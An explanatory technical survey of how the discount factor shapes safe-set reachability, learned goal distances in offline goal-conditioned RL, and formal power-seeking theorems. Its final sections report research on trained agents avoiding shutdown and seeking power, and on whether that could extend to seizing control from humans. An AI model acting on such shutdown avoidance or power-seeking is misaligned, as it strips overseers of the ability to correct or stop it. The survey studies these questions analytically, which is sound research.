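Safety engineers often need to know whether a robot can avoid failure indefinitely from a given state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, gives each state a safety margin that is negative in failure states. It then finds the control policy that maximizes the smallest margin over all future time. If that smallest margin is positive, the robot can remain safe. Exact numerical methods are practical only up to about five continuous state variables, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning.

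Without discounting, the equations for goal-reaching values can have more than one solution. Away from the goal, the value of a state is γ times the best expected value of the next state. At the dead end X, this equation becomes V = γV. For any γ below one, the only solution is V = 0. At γ = 1, every number is a solution, so an algorithm that starts with the wrong value at X may never correct it. Discounting makes the update a contraction, meaning that each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

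Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a contraction for safety margins too. If m(s) is the margin at state s, their equation for deterministic dynamics is

V(s) = (1−γ) · m(s) + γ · min{m(s), best V at the next state}.

With probability 1−γ, the process stops and only the present margin counts. Otherwise, the smaller of the present margin and the future value counts. Fisac and colleagues compared their results with analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *λ-Reachability*, a 2026 paper on humanoid robots, uses the same construction and states that its solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as γ approaches one.

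When γ is below one, the discounted value can be too optimistic. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 for the next n steps, counting the present one, and then inevitably enters a permanent failure state with a margin of −1. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γ^n, so the robot counts as safe if γ^n is below 1/2. At γ = 0.99, this happens when the unavoidable failure is at least 69 steps away. At γ = 0.999, it happens only when the failure is at least 693 steps away.

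The error goes the other way when the robot has to reach a target while avoiding failure. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) prove that their discounted equation never accepts a state from which the robot cannot succeed. The set of accepted states grows with γ and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ approaches one. If the measure of success is −1 in the target and 1 outside it, with negative values counting as success, a state n steps from the target again has a value of 1 − 2γ^n. At γ = 0.99, the equation accepts only states up to 68 steps away.

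In both cases, discounting gives less weight to events beyond the horizon, so the answer is too optimistic when the distant event is a failure and too conservative when it is a success. Hsu and colleagues address this by gradually raising γ towards one during training. In their example of a particle moving past obstacles, the accepted set starts close to the target and expands towards the exact boundary.

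*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again cites the missing contraction as the reason for discounting. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some earlier methods for gaining a contraction by changing what counts as reachable, and proposes a discounted equation, based on accumulated cost, meant to preserve the reachable set.

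First-arrival values also identify which goals are reachable when the dynamics are deterministic, because γ^d is positive for every finite distance d. However, distant goals have tiny values. At γ = 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of about 0.00004, while an unreachable one has a value of zero. When outcomes are random, a positive value shows only that the agent has some chance of arriving. The value approximates the probability of arriving only if γ is so close to one that the time needed to arrive hardly reduces the value.

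## How learned goal values and distances depend on the discount factor

Computing exact goal-reaching values requires a complete model of the environment. No usable model exists for a walking robot in a maze, so researchers train a neural network to estimate the values from recorded experience. The network takes both a state and a goal as inputs, which lets it apply what it learns about one goal to others. Schaul and co-authors proposed such networks in 2015 and called them "universal value function approximators". *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) reports that they showed the usual one-step update for a single goal can also train a network for many goals.

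In most recent work, the network learns offline, from a fixed set of trajectories, without collecting new ones. The usual test is OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a ball, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid crosses a maze, or a robot arm moves cubes and presses buttons. The discount factor γ enters each learning method at a different point.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning builds long-range estimates out of single steps. For a recorded step from s to s′ and a goal g, the algorithm

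1. sets a target of 1 if s is the goal, and γ·V(s′, g) otherwise;
2. moves the estimate V(s, g) a little towards the target;
3. repeats this for other steps and other goals.

The V in the target is itself an estimate, usually from a slowly updated copy of the network. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping, and γ multiplies the bootstrapped term. If the goal is d steps away, the 1 at the goal passes back through d updates, each of which multiplies it by γ, so the estimate settles at γ^d when there is no error.

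Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning (HIQL), a widely used method from 2023, gives a reward r of −1 for each step before the goal and minimises the average of

|τ − 1(u<0)| · u², where u = r + γ·V(s′, g) − V(s, g).

The factor 1(u<0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. When τ is above one half, targets above the current estimate get more weight than targets below it, which biases the estimate towards the best continuation in the data. On this scale, the exact value of a goal d steps away is −(1−γ^d)/(1−γ), which is γ^d shifted down by 1 and then divided by 1−γ. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, convert a value V back into steps with log(1 + (1−γ)V)/log γ.

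### Learning from whole trajectories

Monte Carlo learning picks two states on the same trajectory, counts the steps between them, and trains the value towards γ raised to that count. It doesn't bootstrap, so γ only converts a measured time into a target. The drawback is that the network learns how long the recorded behaviour took, which may be much longer than necessary.

Contrastive learning uses γ to choose the examples. For each recorded state s and action a, the algorithm

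1. draws an offset K, with probability (1−γ)γ^k for K = k;
2. takes the state K steps later as a positive example of a goal, g;
3. takes goals drawn for other states as negative examples;
4. trains a score f(s, a, g) to pick out the right goal, by minimising −log of exp f(s, a, g) divided by the sum of exp f(s, a, g′) over all goals g′ in the batch.

With enough data, the score approaches

log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) − constant,

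where p(g | s, a) is the discounted share of time that the recorded behaviour spends at g after taking a in s, and p(g) is the average of that share over starting points.

The probability that K is at least 500 is γ^500. At γ = 0.99, only 0.66 per cent of positive examples come from that far ahead. At γ = 0.999, 61 per cent do, if the trajectories are long enough. When γ^500 is small, TD learning has a tiny target, and the method here has few distant examples. Because of the logarithm, one extra step lowers the score by about 1−γ at any distance, so differences between distant goals do not shrink. But detecting a 1 per cent difference in frequency takes roughly 10,000 positive examples, unless the network can generalise from similar pairs.

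A related family of methods learns the whole visit distribution with TD updates. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) writes the target as a mixture, with weight 1−γ on the next state and weight γ on the learned visit distribution starting from that state. The value is the average reward under this distribution multiplied by 1/(1−γ), so any error in the average reward grows by the same factor.

### From contrastive scores to the successor distance

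The negative of a contrastive score is not necessarily a distance, because it need not be zero from a state to itself. Myers and colleagues correct for this with the successor distance, which is log p(g | g) − log p(g | s) minimised over policies. The log p(g | g) term makes the distance from a state to itself zero and lets the successor distance obey the triangle inequality. To learn this distance, they write the score as f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d(s, a, g). They represent d with a network built to obey the triangle inequality and c with a second network that takes only the goal as input. They train both on the contrastive loss and then discard c.

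γ has two effects on d. It sets how far ahead the positive examples lie, and it sets the unit, since each certain step adds −log γ. *ChronoSRL* (2026) builds this unit into its objective by training a distance towards −log γ times the number of steps, so that a distance of 1 means one effective horizon.

The discarded term c(g) also depends on γ. For a fixed policy, p(g | s) divided by p(g | g) is the goal-reaching value, so c(g) is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the average of that value over starting states. It measures how hard the goal is to reach from a typical state. If the recorded behaviour eventually reaches every state from every other, these averages all approach 1 as γ approaches 1, and c(g) approaches the same value for every goal.

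In a simulated navigation task where many routes required joining pieces of different trajectories, an agent using the successor distance reached about 80 per cent of goals, compared with about 50 per cent for the best earlier method. The contrastive baseline used the same kind of features without the triangle inequality, so the agent's gain over that baseline comes from adding the inequality.

### Learning distances without discounting

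If discounting makes distant goals hard to tell apart, an obvious remedy is to leave it out. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, charge a fixed cost per step and apply no γ. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions, as it does for walking up and down a hill. With a cost of 1 per step, their method solves

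maximise the average of d(s, g) over random states and goals,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains that cannot stretch. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut. Similarly, the triangle inequality and the constraint keep d(s, g) from exceeding the length of any recorded path from s to g, and the maximisation pushes it up to the length of the shortest one. A state 500 steps from the goal then has a distance of 500, and the next state on the shortest path has a distance of 499, so the two differ by a full step however far away the goal is.

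The guarantee holds only if transitions are deterministic, the data cover the relevant states and goals, and the network can represent any quasimetric. If the constraint holds only to within a small tolerance, the learned distances are stretched by a nearly uniform factor, so most rankings don't change.

The argument fails when outcomes are random. In the earlier gamble, which reaches the goal in 2 or 30 steps with equal probability, both branches appear in the data. Each recorded step imposes its constraint regardless of how likely it was, so the learned distance is 2. The exact temporal distance approaches 16 as γ approaches one, so removing the discount from this objective gives quite a different result from taking that limit.

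γ also has a way of coming back. In practice, Wang and colleagues found it more stable to give less weight to distances that were already large, and they liken this to the effect of a discount factor in Q-learning, a standard TD method.

The undiscounted method was tested on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, using data from a policy that acted at random. On a scale where perfect knowledge of the dynamics scores 100, it scored 86 over nine assorted goals, compared with 22 for ordinary Q-learning and 54 for contrastive learning. But Q-learning with the same quasimetric network also scored 86, which suggests that most of the gain on this measure came from the triangle inequality and little came from dropping γ.

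Results on harder tasks are mixed. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) collects success rates from earlier OGBench studies. Some of these rates appear below, in per cent.

| Task | One-step TD | Contrastive | Quasimetric, no discount | HIQL (one-step TD with subgoals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a giant maze | 0 | 27 | 68 | 46 |
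| Ant in a giant maze | 0 | 16 | 14 | 65 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Moving one cube | 68 | 19 | 5 | 44 |

The undiscounted method does best with the simplest body and worst on the cube. These results compare whole algorithms, so they can't isolate the effect of the discount, but they do show that discounting isn't the only obstacle. In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) replace the local constraints with ones based on what the agent can reach within a finite time, and report results on OGBench that match or beat earlier quasimetric methods.

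### Small differences at long range

An agent that follows a learned value needs to know which of two states is closer to the goal. At γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a value of 0.0066, and moving one step closer raises it by about 1 per cent, or 0.00007. A network whose errors are around 0.001 can't reliably rank two states that are one step apart at that distance. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a distance error of about a tenth of a step when the goal is 10 steps away and about 15 steps when it is 500 away.

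The exact difference between neighbouring states, one d steps from the goal and the other d−1, is (1−γ)γ^(d−1).

| Steps to the goal | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0387 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 500 | below 10^−20 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | below 10^−20 | below 10^−10 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |

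The discount factor that maximizes the difference in value between neighboring distances depends on the distance d to the goal. Setting the derivative to zero gives γ = 1 − 1/d, where the effective horizon equals d. Even then, the difference is only about 0.37/d, and it shrinks as d grows because the range from 0 to 1 is divided among more steps.

This trade-off assumes that errors are proportional to the range of values. On HIQL's scale, where each step gives a reward of −1, the difference in value between neighbours is γ^(d−1) and the range is at most 1/(1−γ). Both grow as γ rises. The trade-off still holds if the network's error grows in proportion to the range, but if the error stays fixed in absolute terms, raising γ does not reduce resolution. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the network, its loss and how it is scaled.

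Ahn and colleagues looked for ranking errors directly by plotting HIQL's learned value along near-optimal trajectories of 250 to 2,000 steps in four long-distance tasks. On a shortest path, the value should rise all the way to the goal. It did rise near the goal, where it closely matched the exact value. Further away it went up and down, although HIQL compares states 25 steps apart for the ant and 100 for the humanoid, not immediate neighbours.

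They also showed that this affects behaviour. HIQL has a high-level policy that proposes subgoals and a low-level policy that tries to reach them. On eight maze tasks, many of its success rates were below 20 per cent. When Ahn and colleagues replaced the proposed subgoals with correct nearby ones and left the low-level policy unchanged, success rose to around 90 per cent. Because the same training rule had worked for the low-level policy, they attribute the failures to the long-range values used to train the high-level one. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion analytically. For a simple delayed-goal setting, it derives how the separation between success and failure shrinks with time until local errors can hide it.

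### Errors that pass from step to step

Bootstrapping adds a second problem, because an error in V(s′, g) enters the target for V(s, g), and then the target for the state before that. If every update adds the same error e, the total at distance d is e(1−γ^d)/(1−γ). For a goal 500 steps away, this is about 99e at γ = 0.99 and 394e at γ = 0.999. These errors harm the ranking of neighbouring states mainly because they vary from state to state. Identical errors would shift neighbouring values by nearly the same amount.

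*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) separated this problem from discounting by setting γ to 1. The test environment is a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. With no discount, the exact values of neighbouring states differ by 1 everywhere, so any loss of accuracy comes from learning.

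One experiment compared one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up the rewards over 64 steps before bootstrapping. Both have the same exact solution, but the second needs 64 times fewer bootstrapping steps. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the end, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

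The same pattern held at scale. None of the standard methods tested on four of the hardest OGBench tasks solved all four, even when trained on up to a billion recorded steps. Networks of up to 591 million parameters did not fix this. Adding up rewards over several steps before bootstrapping improved both final performance and the benefit from extra data on many of the tasks.

"Horizon reduction" in this work reduces the number of bootstrapped estimates between the agent and a distant reward, without discounting that reward more heavily. The n-step target is the discounted sum of n rewards plus γ^n times the value n steps later, so a reward 500 steps away keeps its weight of γ^500.

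### What happens when γ goes up or down

Ahn and colleagues' remedy changes both how much weight a distant goal has and how many updates away it is. It treats n recorded steps as a single step, with one reward and one factor of γ. At n = 10 and γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away is 50 updates away and has a weight of 0.99^50, or about 0.61. One-step learning with a discount factor of γ^(1/n), here about 0.999, gives the goal the same weight but needs 500 updates.

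*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Ahn and colleagues' experiments, rescaling the discount alone does not reproduce the gains from longer steps. The two should perform about equally well if fading values were the whole problem, so this is good evidence that the number of updates matters in addition to the shape of the discount curve.

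Contrastive methods do not bootstrap, but raising γ has not made them work well on long-horizon tasks either. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) tested γ = 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 on such tasks. Success stayed low, and every setting did worse than the paper's own method, which kept γ at 0.99 and planned through waypoints. One explanation the paper offers is that sampling more examples from the distant future makes it harder for the network to distinguish near goals from far ones.

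The best discount factor also varies by task. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses one discount factor to draw contrastive examples and another for the agent's rewards, and varies only the first. A humanoid in a U-shaped maze explored better with smaller values. An ant in a hard maze explored faster at 0.91, though its final level of exploration was much the same as with other values. A robot arm did best at 0.99.

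Lowering γ has an older justification. Zhou and colleagues summarise work from 2015 onwards which found that a lower discount factor limits the complexity of the policies an agent can end up with, acts as a regulariser (a restraint against fitting noise) and makes offline estimates more pessimistic. An agent with little data may therefore do better with a lower γ than the one its designers use to evaluate it. Zhou and colleagues add that lowering γ is not realistic when rewards are sparse and the goal is far away. As the table above shows, an agent 500 steps from the goal has almost nothing to learn from at γ = 0.9.

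### Joining short segments into long ones

A chain of 500 updates is not the only way to cover 500 steps. Since distances obey the triangle inequality, exact values in a deterministic environment satisfy V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w)·V(w, g), with equality when w lies on a shortest path. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, turn this into a learning rule:

1. pick two states on a recorded trajectory and a third, w, between them;
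2. set the target to V(s, w)·V(w, g), replacing either factor by its exact value, γ or 1, if it covers one step or none;
3. move V(s, g) towards the target, with more pull from targets above the current estimate.

γ appears only for segments of at most one step, and multiplication does the rest. With well-chosen midpoints, two segments of 1 step make one of 2, then 4, then 8, so nine rounds cover 512 steps. The paper proves that random midpoints also need a number of rounds proportional to log T on average in the ideal case, where T is the length of the trajectory. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) splits every segment at its midpoint and trains the short pieces before the long ones that depend on them.

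Repeated halving takes fewer rounds than one-step learning, but it doesn't always reduce error, because each long estimate combines the errors of its two halves. Suppose every update adds the same absolute error e and single steps are exact. At γ = 0.99 and 512 steps, one-step learning accumulates an error of about 99e. Repeated halving accumulates only about 4e, because each half's error is multiplied by the other half's small value. If every update instead adds the same relative error, total relative error grows in proportion to the number of steps under both rules, so halving loses this advantage.

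Joining segments worked better overall in the experiments. Park and Oberai's team trained on a billion recorded steps per environment and used the same policy extraction method for the first three columns, tuning only one coefficient. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Joining segments | Quasimetric, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 | 3 |
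| Button puzzle, 4×5 | 19 | 47 | 97 | 0 |
| Button puzzle, 4×6 | 13 | 37 | 51 | 0 |

Monte Carlo learning, which has no chain, matched the new method in the maze but did worse on the puzzles. Multi-step TD learning came close to the new method, but only after the researchers tuned the number of steps for each task.

### Goals that no trajectory reaches

Raising γ cannot add examples that are missing from the data. If trajectories are 200 steps long, a contrastive method never draws a positive example 300 steps ahead, even at γ = 0.999. Goals from other trajectories serve as negative examples, so training lowers their scores even if the agent could reach them. If a state and a goal never appear in the same trajectory, Monte Carlo learning has no observed travel time between them to learn from.

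Transitive RL doesn't update these pairs either, because it takes its midpoints from a single trajectory. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point this out in *GTRL* and add a one-step TD target, which needs only a recorded step and any goal. If two trajectories cross, TD updates can carry value from one to the other through the shared state. The TD target also averages over possible next states, whereas joining segments gives the value of the luckiest recorded path when outcomes are random. Across nineteen OGBench tasks, the combined method had the highest average success rate of the methods tested.

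ChronoSRL treats the missing pairs as censored, the statistical term for a waiting time that exceeds the period of observation. It raises their distance only to a margin of about one effective horizon, so a goal that the agent did not reach within the record counts as far away rather than unreachable. Some of these goals may be close by a route that the record doesn't include, and for those the margin is too large.

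When a learned value is near 0, the goal may be distant, unreachable or simply missing from the data.

### Training across many time scales

Because the best discount factor depends on the distance, a network with one γ is always a compromise. Dutenhefner and colleagues work this out for methods that treat k recorded steps as one. For a goal d steps away and a subgoal Δ steps closer, the difference in value is

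γ^((d−Δ)/k) · (1 − γ^(Δ/k))/(1−γ).

The first factor is small when k is too low for the distance, and the second is small when k is so high that the two states are hard to tell apart. For small Δ, the best k is about −d·log γ. At γ = 0.99, this is about 5 for a goal 500 steps away and 20 for one 2,000 steps away. As before, the best k matches the effective horizon to the distance.

To test this, they trained a separate value network for each k and measured the rank correlation between its ordering of states and their true progress towards the goal. In the ball maze, the correlation for k = 1 fell to about zero by a distance of 0.4 on their scale, while for k = 8 it was still about 0.5 at twice that distance. Small k did better at short distances, and the best k rose with distance in every environment, up to 3 for the ant and 13 for the humanoid.

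Their method trains one network that takes k as an extra input. For each candidate subgoal, it computes the improvement in value at several scales, exponentiates each improvement and averages the results, so the scale with the clearest signal has the most influence on the policy. The method doesn't need to estimate the distance first. On OGBench, it raised the average success rate by 25 percentage points over HIQL and by 7 points over Ahn and colleagues' method with a fixed k.

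Other papers vary γ itself. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) keeps a separate value estimate for each of several discount factors and mixes them according to their apparent confidence in the current state. On eight small benchmarks, this helped most where rewards came late, and it beat the best single discount factor on MountainCar and on swinging up a two-link pendulum. It made little difference to balancing a pole. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines such estimates to approximate non-exponential discount curves. For example, averaging equally over all γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1+t).

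With general rewards, estimates at different γ can favor different actions and all be correct. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a branch with successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50, which the agent takes only at intermediate discount factors. For a single goal in a deterministic environment, the shortest route is best at every γ, so if the estimates favor different actions, at least one of them is wrong. A mixture over time scales then helps by relying on whichever estimate is most accurate at that distance from the goal.

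### The part of a value that does not depend on the goal

A learned value V(s, g) is the sum of its average over all goals, which depends only on the state, and a remainder that depends on both the state and the goal. The average is the closer of the two to formal power. No published study appears to have measured how this average changes with the discount factor.

Exact values for the open corridor of 101 cells provide a baseline for learned ones. The goal-independent part accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in exact goal-reaching values at γ = 0.9, 3 per cent at 0.95 and 8 per cent at 0.99, and the share approaches 10 per cent as γ approaches one. The differences between cells vanish in that limit, but those that depend on the goal shrink slightly faster. The share might be larger in learned values if the network fails to distinguish distant goals and predicts from the state alone,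 or smaller if noise is much larger than both parts.

The closest evidence is about policies rather than learned values or distances. Zhou and colleagues varied the discount factor γ that determines how far ahead training goals lie. At γ = 1, all later states on the trajectory are equally likely to be chosen as goals. At test time, a planner with perfect knowledge gave the policies subgoals at a fixed short distance, so policies trained on distant goals did not face a harder task. Policies trained only to imitate the data still performed much worse as the training goals moved further away, while the performance of those trained with a value function declined less.

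They then measured how strongly each policy's action responded to small changes in the goal and in the state. As γ rose, the share of the response due to the goal fell, in every type of policy they tried and even for nearby goals. They attribute this to distant goals providing little information about the next action. For example, if the task is to place three cubes, six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement does not determine which cube to pick up first. They prove that, for data from a policy that acts on the current state alone, states further in the future never carry more information about the present action than nearer ones.

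One experiment tested whether the loss of sensitivity does harm by training long-horizon policies to copy how a short-horizon policy responds to the state. This also restored much of the response to the goal. Success rose from 4 to 30 per cent at moving three cubes, and from 40 to 57 per cent at moving two.

These results show that training on distant goals can make behaviour less dependent on the goal, but not that the underlying values become less dependent on it. The discount factor here selects training goals, and the experiments measured actions. A policy could take the same actions for different goals even if its value function still distinguishes them.

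Measuring the values directly would require training the same network at several discount factors, averaging over a fixed set of goals, and comparing the result with exact values. Some learning methods are poorly suited to this because they leave the scale for each goal undetermined. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) describes a way of learning values only up to a factor that depends on the goal. This factor doesn't affect the best action for each goal, but it would give some goals more weight in the average for reasons unrelated to the environment. Contrastive scores have the same problem because they contain c(g), which also changes with γ.

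## What the results imply for trained agents and shortened horizons

The theorems about formal power concern an agent that always finds the best policy for its discount factor γ. How a trained agent treats the future also depends on how long its designers make each training episode, on the agent's limits in planning, and perhaps on its own goals.

### Four kinds of horizon

People use the word "horizon" for at least four different things:

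- The training discount is the γ that the learning algorithm applies to later rewards.
- The episode length is the number of steps before the environment resets.
- The planning reach is how many steps ahead the agent can work out the effects of its actions.
- The goal reach is how far ahead the outcomes lie that the trained agent acts to bring about.

A system's discount factor, episode length and credit window can imply very different horizons. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains language models in episodes of only two steps, but each step is a complete piece of writing, such as a set of software tests. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repeats one of the *MONA* experiments on a small grid, with γ = 1 and episodes of up to 50 steps. In some runs, the algorithm gives each action credit only for rewards within a window of one or four steps, which shortens the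 horizon even though γ stays at 1.

Training with γ = 1 in a short episode differs from the γ = 1 case in the theorems, where any fixed number of early steps carries no weight. In an undiscounted episode of 50 steps, each step carries 2 per cent of the weight, so a ten-step detour can lose the agent a fifth of the reward it might have received. The agent therefore can't ignore rewards along the way, as an average-optimal policy does. The episode also resets whatever the agent does, unless it can tamper with the clock.

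The training settings reveal least about how far ahead an agent's goals extend. Farquhar's team point out that language models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that works over longer spans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) adds that rewards change a network during training but do not ensure that it will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. An agent trained at γ = 0.99 may therefore have goals that extend much further than 100 steps, or no stable goals at all.

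### Caring about the future and seeing far into it

A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that agents seek the most powerful states within the limit of their farsightedness. Turner, who posts there as TurnTrout, replied in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019) that farsightedness in his theorems means only the discount factor γ, not how far ahead the agent can plan. The agent works out the best policy for the whole future, and γ only sets how much rewards at different times count. He agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only within k steps of its current state.

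An example from his post helps explain why. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career but still allows college afterwards. Trade school is like going north in Turner and colleagues' small environment. It gives more power, but for most reward functions a student who already knows the rewards does better by going straight to college.

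Now suppose the student learns the rewards only after choosing a school. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to one, trade school is worth about 3/4 on average because it keeps all three careers open, while college is worth about 2/3. The student should now choose trade school every time. Limited foresight has made power-seeking more common without any change in γ, so planning only a short way ahead isn't a safeguard in itself.

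Planning ability also affects how much power an agent has. Turner and colleagues define a version of formal power for suboptimal agents. They replace the best policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows, and average its normalised value in the same way.

In one example, the agent starts with an astronomical number of actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. The table gives the agent's power at γ = 1 with independent uniform rewards.

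| What the agent knows | Power at the start | Power on the left | Power on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the start, these agents get the average of one draw from the reward distribution, the best of three draws and the best of five, respectively. Although γ is the same for both, the partly informed agent gains more power by going left and the fully informed agent gains more by going right. At γ = 1, an optimal agent cannot raise its expected power, but an agent that is still learning can do so by learning more.

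### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. In a simplified Pac-Man, A contains only death by ghost, and B contains eating a cherry and eating an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a utility maximiser chooses death under two of the six orders and survival under the other four.

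Their condition generalises this count. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes it favour A can be rearranged in n ways that make it favour B, and no rearranged setting is counted twice. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that make the procedure favour B as settings that make it favour A. A procedure that picks among the three outcomes at random satisfies the condition, while one that always picks death does not.

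The discount factor doesn't appear in this theorem, but the horizon still matters because it determines which outcomes the settings rank. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions. If climbing down a ladder is the only way to survive, an agent that maximises a reward attached to its first action chooses one of the other four actions under most reward functions, and so dies. By the same counting argument, an agent that maximises a reward attached to the screen at step 1,000 usually leaves the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it.

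How well an agent explores during training also limits what its rewards can make it do. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and receives a reward for each item it holds at the end. It stays in the first room only if the key there is worth more than the sword outside, and swapping the two values makes it leave. They speculate that better training algorithms are more retargetable and will therefore show stronger tendencies.

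This extends the theory to a much wider class of agents, but it still counts settings without measuring how likely each one is. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases where the result doesn't apply or isn't a cause for concern. For example, they consider an AI less worrying, but also less useful, if people can retarget it only over immediate actions.

### Goals that fit the training data

Forecasting what a trained agent will do requires some account of which goals training produces. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the fact that training data usually fit more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explain this behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the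 end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its training behaviour is optimal. They then place the agent in an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never saw in training. Training does not determine the rewards of these unseen states, so swapping their rewards gives another reward function that fits the training data equally well.

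The discount factor affects whether shutdown is optimal by changing v, the discounted number of times the agent can visit some other state, counted from the next step on. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of x once, and the other state gives y on each visit. If shutdown is optimal, x is at least v·y. If v exceeds 1, swapping the two rewards makes the repeatable state worth at least v·x, which is more than the y that shutdown now gives. If n reachable states each have v above 1, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n goals for every one under which it chooses shutdown, a share of at least n/(n+1).

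For example, suppose the unfamiliar state leads into a corridor of 100 cells and the agent can stay in any of them. A cell d steps away has v = γ^(d−1)/(1−γ).

| γ | Cells with v above 1 | Guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

In this setting, a goal that favours staying on at one discount factor also favours it at every higher one. Relative to the next step, shutdown is worth x at every γ, while the value of staying on cannot fall as γ rises, because Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative.

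The high shares at moderate discount factors depend on shutdown giving reward only once. In the eight-state world, the terminal state X gives reward at every step. If shutdown also did so here, the guarantee would fail at every γ below one for cells more than one step away. When the two rewards are nearly equal and no other state gives reward, the agent prefers the nearer state, even if the rewards are swapped.

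Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work that relaxes them. They assume that the sets of states and actions are finite, that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is chosen at random during training, and that no familiar state is reachable from the new state. The argument also requires the unfamiliar states to be unreachable during training. Otherwise, a large reward at one of them could make the training behaviour suboptimal, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the data. The γ in the result is the learned goal's discount factor, so applying the result to a system trained at γ = 0.99 assumes that the learned goal has the same discount factor.

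### From avoiding shutdown to seizing control

Even a strong tendency to avoid shutdown would not establish that AI agents will disempower humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: power would help with many goals, agents will pursue it, and they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few rob banks to get it. He argues that the theorems establish that agents preserve their options and avoid shutdown, but the fear of a takeover depends on the third claim.

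Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. This might bridge this gap, but Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for it. An agent that likes to keep its options open might not want to disempower people, because that could leave it with fewer agents to interact with. An agent with power in the formal sense could also want to use it to save whales.

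He is right about what Turner and colleagues have proved, because their environments contain no people at any value of γ. The maze experiments with two agents give the conjecture some support, since independent goals were enough to create conflict, but the conflict was only over a blocked corridor.

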